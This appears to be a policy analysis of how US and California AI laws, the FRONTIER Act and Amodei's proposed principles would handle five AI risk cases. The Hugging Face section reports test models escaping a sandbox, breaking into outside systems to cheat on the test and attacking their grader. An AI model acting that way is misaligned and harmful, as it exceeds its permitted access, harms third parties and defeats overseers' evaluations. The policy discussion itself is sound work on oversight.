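| Models that entered outside systems during tests | California said the Hugging Face attack did not meet its reporting threshold, and a lower compute threshold alone would probably not have changed that (judgment). | A cap of 10^24 FLOP would have ruled out training such models, but export and location controls would not have mattered (judgment). | In part: OpenAI's framework calls for cyber tests, but no joint pledge addressed unintended hacking until September 2026. | A duty to contain models during tests and to report any break-in, even a harmless one (judgment). |
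| Attacks using cheap open-weight models | Often not, because many of these models probably fall below 10^26 FLOP, and the duties bind developers and not attackers (judgment). | Not after release, because an attacker needs only a few chips to run downloaded weights (judgment). | Only if the developer had tested the model and chosen to keep the weights private (judgment). | A check before anyone publishes the weights, and better defenses for the victims (judgment). |
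| Unreleased models that speed up AI research | In part: California makes large developers report on the risks of internal use but does not limit that use. | A cap on single training runs would do little, while a limit on the share of chips used for research would slow it directly (judgment). | In part: Anthropic waits 14 days, while OpenAI's High threshold requires only better security. | A speed limit that outsiders can check and a government can enforce (judgment). |
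| Developers that signed nothing or work abroad | Yes for a domestic developer above the threshold, but a fine means little to a company with no business in the country (judgment). | Export controls slow foreign developers, but a cap would bind them only if their own government enforced it (judgment). | No, because a promise binds only the company that makes it. | An agreement between governments, and a way to reach capable models below the threshold (judgment). |
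| Small specialized biology models | No American threshold now applies, though the revoked 2023 order set one at 10^23 operations. | MIRI's draft treaty would require approval above 10^22 FLOP and leave smaller runs alone. | Mostly not, because company frameworks concern the company's own general-purpose models (judgment). | A rule written for biological models or for the laboratories that make DNA (judgment). |

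### Why California's law missed the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI disclosed the best-known of the testing incidents on July 21, 2026. It had been testing several models' cyber capabilities in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* (2026), the models found a previously unknown flaw in a server that passed software packages into the test environment, and used it to get online. They then combined other flaws with login credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained information that would let them cheat on the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

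The damage was minimal and nobody was hurt, but Amodei (2026) takes the incident seriously in *We Must Pace the Frontier* because the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the software that graded them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the whole internet, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. That is a guess about future models, but the incident showed that testing for a danger can itself be dangerous.

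California's SB 53 did not cover the attack. State officials said it fell short of the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. IT之家 (ITHome) reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish attributed the gap to the law's reliance on a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP alone. He may be right that the models were too small, but outsiders can't confirm this because OpenAI has not published their training compute.

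SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident was also an obstacle, because it leaves out most break-ins that hurt nobody. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would probably have brought the models under the law, but OpenAI still might not have had to report what the models did. McCandlish's statement is therefore at most a partial explanation.

Each half needs its own fix. Anthropic's proposal to lower the threshold would address the first, and a panel of experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom has proposed a fix for the second. Wiblin writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that under the panel's November 2026 plan, companies would report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone, and most deadlines would fall from 15 days to two.

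In August, OpenAI asked that SB 53 require companies to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* calls this a surprising reversal, while Diario TI sees a change of emphasis, since OpenAI's 2025 letter to Newsom about state rules did not mention SB 53. Monitoring might stop the next escape, while reporting helps officials learn from one that has already happened.

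California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for its agents' attacks, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. General liability law doesn't depend on how much compute a model took to train. But a court acts only after an attack, and the case may take years.

### Attackers who download a model

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to closed ones. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones, but not novel, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026).

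For the resold accounts, a company can detect misuse and cut off access. It can't do this for a model that runs on the attacker's own machines. Controls on hardware don't help much either, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the 16 chips that MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep unmonitored can hold:

16 × 80 = 1,280 gigabytes

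A model with 700 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 700 gigabytes. A criminal group could therefore run a very large open-weight model without breaking that part of the strictest proposal for a compute cap. A cap could have prevented such a model only by stopping its developer from training it.

A compute threshold applies earlier, to the developer, but many open-weight models fall below it. For example, MIRI's estimate of DeepSeek-R1's training compute is below the European threshold and the American ones. Most ordinary cybercrime also causes much less damage than the $1 billion minimum in California's definition of catastrophic risk.

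In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi argues that a law can't let anyone publish any open model in all circumstances and also prevent catastrophic misuse of open models. Supporters of open weights fear that a regulator given any power over publication would use it broadly. Both points are sound, and they suggest that any limit on publication should apply only to models that meet a high and specific threshold of danger, such as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws without human help.

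Better defense would probably have done more against the attacks of autumn 2026 than either compute limits or company promises. The British agency thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. In September, two members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which also takes a defensive approach. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, the bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines for tracking AI agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do. An organization could use these guidelines against any agent, whoever trained its model.

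### Research that happens before release

Most rules for AI models still treat public release as the main event. But a model can speed up the development of its successor while only the company's own staff can use it. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of AI's growing ability to help build the next generation. At Anthropic, Claude writes more than 80% of the code that goes into the company's systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). (Writing most of the code is still a long way from doing research without people.)

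SB 53 requires large developers to provide summaries of internal risks, which give officials information but no way to slow development. The summaries may also miss important models, because a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP could be a very good research assistant.

A company can hold back a model from its own employees, as Anthropic did when it delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, according to The Straits Times. No law or joint pledge required the delay, and a rival could have deployed a similar model internally the same week without telling anyone. Voluntary restraint sets a company back more in this case than in the other four, because the company loses research speed as well as sales.

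### Developers that stay outside

A law binds domestic companies even if they stay out of voluntary pledges, as Microsoft and Amazon did with the White House accord. Wiblin notes that California law can also apply to some companies based elsewhere if they do business in the state.

It is much harder to reach a foreign laboratory that posts a model's weights online and has no office, customers or money in the country. Europe can restrict a model's access to the European market, which hurts a company that wants to sell there. But a developer that gives its model away has less to lose, and users may already have copies.

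Chips provide some leverage over foreign developers, because many of them use American hardware or rent it. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have used this leverage by placing duties on companies that supply computing power. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) points out that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put duties only on model developers. The new federal licensing rule for rented chips restores part of this leverage, but it targets developers in China and other embargoed countries, not careless developers in general.

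Small laboratories can also stay outside the rules without leaving the country. One that distills a strong model with little compute may stay below every compute and revenue threshold. If the European Commission learned of the model, it could use its power to designate smaller models, but no American state has given its officials such a power.

### Biology models that are too narrow to count

Suppose a university trains a model with 5 billion parameters on 4 trillion letters of DNA. Treating each letter as a token, the rule of thumb gives:

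6 × (5 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP

The university would have had to report this model under the separate biological threshold in Biden's 2023 order. The training run used less than 1/800 of the compute set by the current American threshold. Lowering that threshold wouldn't bring the model under California's or New York's laws, because they cover only general-purpose models. Europe's power to designate smaller models probably wouldn't cover it either, since that power also concerns general-purpose models.

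Company frameworks might catch the danger that arises when a general model can operate a specialized biology model. OpenAI tests its models with the best available tools, so its testers could discover that access to the specialized model makes the general one much more dangerous. They would not discover what an expert could do with the specialized model alone.

A law could bring back the 2023 threshold for biological data, perhaps with an exemption for models that cannot handle dangerous organisms. It could also require DNA suppliers to screen their orders. A designed sequence can't infect anyone until a laboratory makes the DNA, so screening would work whatever software had produced the design. Neither measure depends on how general or large the model is.

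### What the FRONTIER Act would change

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The bill starts with the same compute threshold as the state laws, then uses money to decide how much each company must do. As the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains, there are three levels:

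- Any company that has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, or started to, must publish a report on each new frontier model it deploys and report critical safety incidents.
- A company that also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years must follow a published safety framework that meets federal minimum standards. It must also undergo a yearly audit.
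- A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period must also retain an independent verification organization, which is an outside assessor that the Commerce Department licenses.

The second level would cover some companies that are exempt from SB 53's heavier duties, which apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A laboratory with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending would qualify. But a company must meet both the revenue and spending thresholds, so a laboratory that had spent $5 billion of its investors' money and sold nothing would still not need a framework.

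The most original part of the bill is its assessors, who would have continuing access to a company's unredacted records and would judge whether its precautions were good enough, not just whether it followed its own document. Fathom, an organization that supports the bill, likes that competing assessors could improve their methods without waiting for Congress to amend the law. The government would have to revoke an assessor's license if models the assessor had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the assessor showed that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the company then failed to carry out (U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026)). This exception would give assessors a strong reason to document the problems they find.

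Assessors would also have a reason to be lenient, because the companies they assess choose them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. CalMatters reports that California's panel suggested having officials assign the auditors. The FRONTIER Act relies instead on licensing rules about conflicts of interest and a yearly report to Congress on whether assessors are independent.

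The standard assessors would apply is also weaker than it sounds, because precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose an assessor estimates a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an attack costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, so a model with expected benefits of $20 billion would pass. Few regulators would accept those odds for a dam or an airliner. thezvi objects that the bill never requires a company to bring catastrophic risk below a set level.

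The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. No federal official could use any other power to restrict a frontier model on these grounds.

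That limit matters because the government has already improvised. On June 12, 2026, according to CSIS, it used export controls to block people who were not US citizens from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The bill would give companies more protection against such orders, although officials might argue that a particular export restriction had a different justification.

Of the five cases, the FRONTIER Act would do the most to address models that escape during tests. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control even if nobody is hurt, which closes one of SB 53's two gaps. The other gap remains because a model must still exceed 10^26 operations to be covered. The Act would also require large developers to report risks from internal use. An emergency order could stop that use, but only if a catastrophe were imminent, and ordinary research that keeps getting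 faster might never meet that test.

The bill does little about the remaining cases. Publishing a covered model's weights might require a new report, but only an emergency order could stop the publication, and no order can recall the copies afterward. The bill covers foreign developers if they do business with Americans, but the same enforcement problem applies. It excludes narrow biology models because its definition of a covered model requires broad training data and a wide range of uses.

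The FRONTIER Act's worst flaw is its rule for updating the compute threshold. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the Commerce official in charge would have to take better algorithms into account but could only raise the threshold, never lower it. Better algorithms call for a lower threshold. Congress could fix this by changing a few words.

Critics on both sides have larger objections. Some in the industry complained about an "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The sponsors answer that small companies would be exempt from the expensive parts. People who want stronger rules object more that the bill would bar states from imposing their own duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, a clause aimed at the California,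 New York and Illinois laws. thezvi worries that nobody else could enforce the rules if the federal official in charge had no interest in doing so. Supporters prefer one national standard to fifty different ones, but a national minimum that states could exceed would give companies much of the same clarity with less risk.

The bill is still in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. This Congress ends in early January 2027, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

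### Amodei's five principles

In the second part of his essay, published on November 30, Amodei outlined a stricter law for companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists five principles:

1. Companies must assess risks when they start training a new frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They must make serious incidents public.
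2. A government agency, or an outside body that the government has authorized, must test and audit the models. Officials could block a release, or stop training or internal use, if the risk to society was unacceptable.
3. Companies must admit independent evaluators with access close to that of employees.
4. A company must wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next generation. The responsible agency could extend the wait.
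5. Once a model reaches a given level of capability, it must meet matching standards for safety and security. If it doesn't, officials could stop its training or deployment.

Amodei would let states set stricter rules in most areas, whereas the FRONTIER Act would override those rules. He would also keep companies liable for damage they carelessly cause, even if they followed every AI rule, so a lawsuit like Bonta's could still go ahead.

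In the case of the Hugging Face attack, these principles would have required OpenAI to assess the internal prototype before its staff used it and to disclose the incident publicly, and evaluators could have examined the test environment. The principles would also bind domestic companies that have signed no voluntary commitments. But they cover only companies near the frontier, so they would do little about the risks from older open-weight models or small biology models. For foreign developers, Amodei relies on export controls and negotiations with China.

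### How a waiting period would work

The fourth principle deals most directly with AI that speeds up AI research. Without a wait, a company could put a new model to work on its successor the day training ends. The wait limits how often that can happen:

maximum generations per year = 365 ÷ waiting period in days

A wait of 14 days, Anthropic's current practice, allows up to 26 generations a year. A 60-day wait allows six, and a 90-day wait allows four. The real numbers would be lower because training also takes time. The rule would therefore barely slow companies while people still do much of the work and each generation takes months, but it would matter a great deal if AI could design and train a successor in a week. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Researchers could also use the wait to study the new model before depending on its work.

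The formula limits the number of steps but not their size. A company could make each generation a bigger jump, or divide an improvement into versions too small to count as "much more capable". It could also keep using the previous model during the wait. Two companies might use each other's new models unless the law covered models bought from outside. The agency would need a clear measure of capability, access to records of which model did which work, and the power to extend the wait if companies found ways around it.

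Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks the proposed waits are too short. He told TechCrunch that nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today" (Common Dreams, 2026). His concern is reasonable, since even four large steps a year could be very fast. A longer wait would slow progress further, but it would also give companies a stronger reason to cheat and foreign competitors more time to catch up.

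Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project raise the deeper objection that nobody can reliably tell from tests how dangerous a model will be. They fear that companies would carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". Unreliable testing is a serious problem for the second and fifth principles, which depend on tests. It is less serious for the waiting period, which applies to every large advance whether or not a test finds a danger. Representative Greg Casar answered the essay by renewing his call for a ban, which Amodei still rejects.

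Brivael Le Pogam, cofounder of the AI video start-up Argil, asks who would restrain the officials with the power to shut models down. Amodei would require clear procedures and limit the grounds for blocking a release, but he can't guarantee that an agency would use its judgment well. The waiting period leaves officials less discretion than case-by-case approval does, at least until they extend it.

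David Sacks objects to the 10^25 FLOP threshold that Anthropic favors. He puts leading models at about 10^27, a hundred times higher, and warns that small companies would bear the cost, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). His figure may be right for the largest models, but Anthropic's disclosure four days later means a threshold near 10^27 would miss much of what the company builds. Limiting the rule to large developers, as Anthropic recommends, would address his concern about start-ups better than raising the compute threshold.

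Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with many of the principles but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He notes that its lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill, the October draft on overriding state rules, which would also have let the government block a model only to prevent imminent catastrophic harm. Sacks had attacked an Anthropic-written draft that month for covering too many companies (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). Bullock's complaint is about the company's conduct and doesn't weaken the principles. As a fair test, he proposes writing the bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

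### California's attempt to go first

California may act before Congress does. The panel's November plan would set minimum safety standards for every large frontier company, license independent evaluators and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Companies would report quarterly how they divide their compute, and the state could cap the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research. This cap would address internal research more directly than any other proposal now before lawmakers. The new reporting rule would cover escapes like the one at Hugging Face.

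Opinion on shutdown powers has changed quickly. CSIS compared state bills in a study of developments through June 2026 and concluded that the "kill switch" in SB 1047 had lost support. None of the newer bills it examined in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York had one. A month later, two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, and by November the governor who had vetoed SB 1047 was promoting a kill switch.

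The cap on AI research is less secure. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra welcomed the plan's standards, evaluators, incident reports and shutdown power, but Wiblin noticed that Becerra did not mention the cap. Companies may also challenge the law in court, arguing that it restricts speech, reaches beyond California's borders or lets the state shut down a model without due process.

A law's timing could matter as much as its content. A California law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, but Wiblin cites evidence that full recursive self-improvement might become possible as early as summer 2027. Lawmakers could make the law take effect the day the governor signs it, but only with a two-thirds vote in both houses. If they instead passed it by a simple majority in a special session, it would take effect about three months after the session ended.
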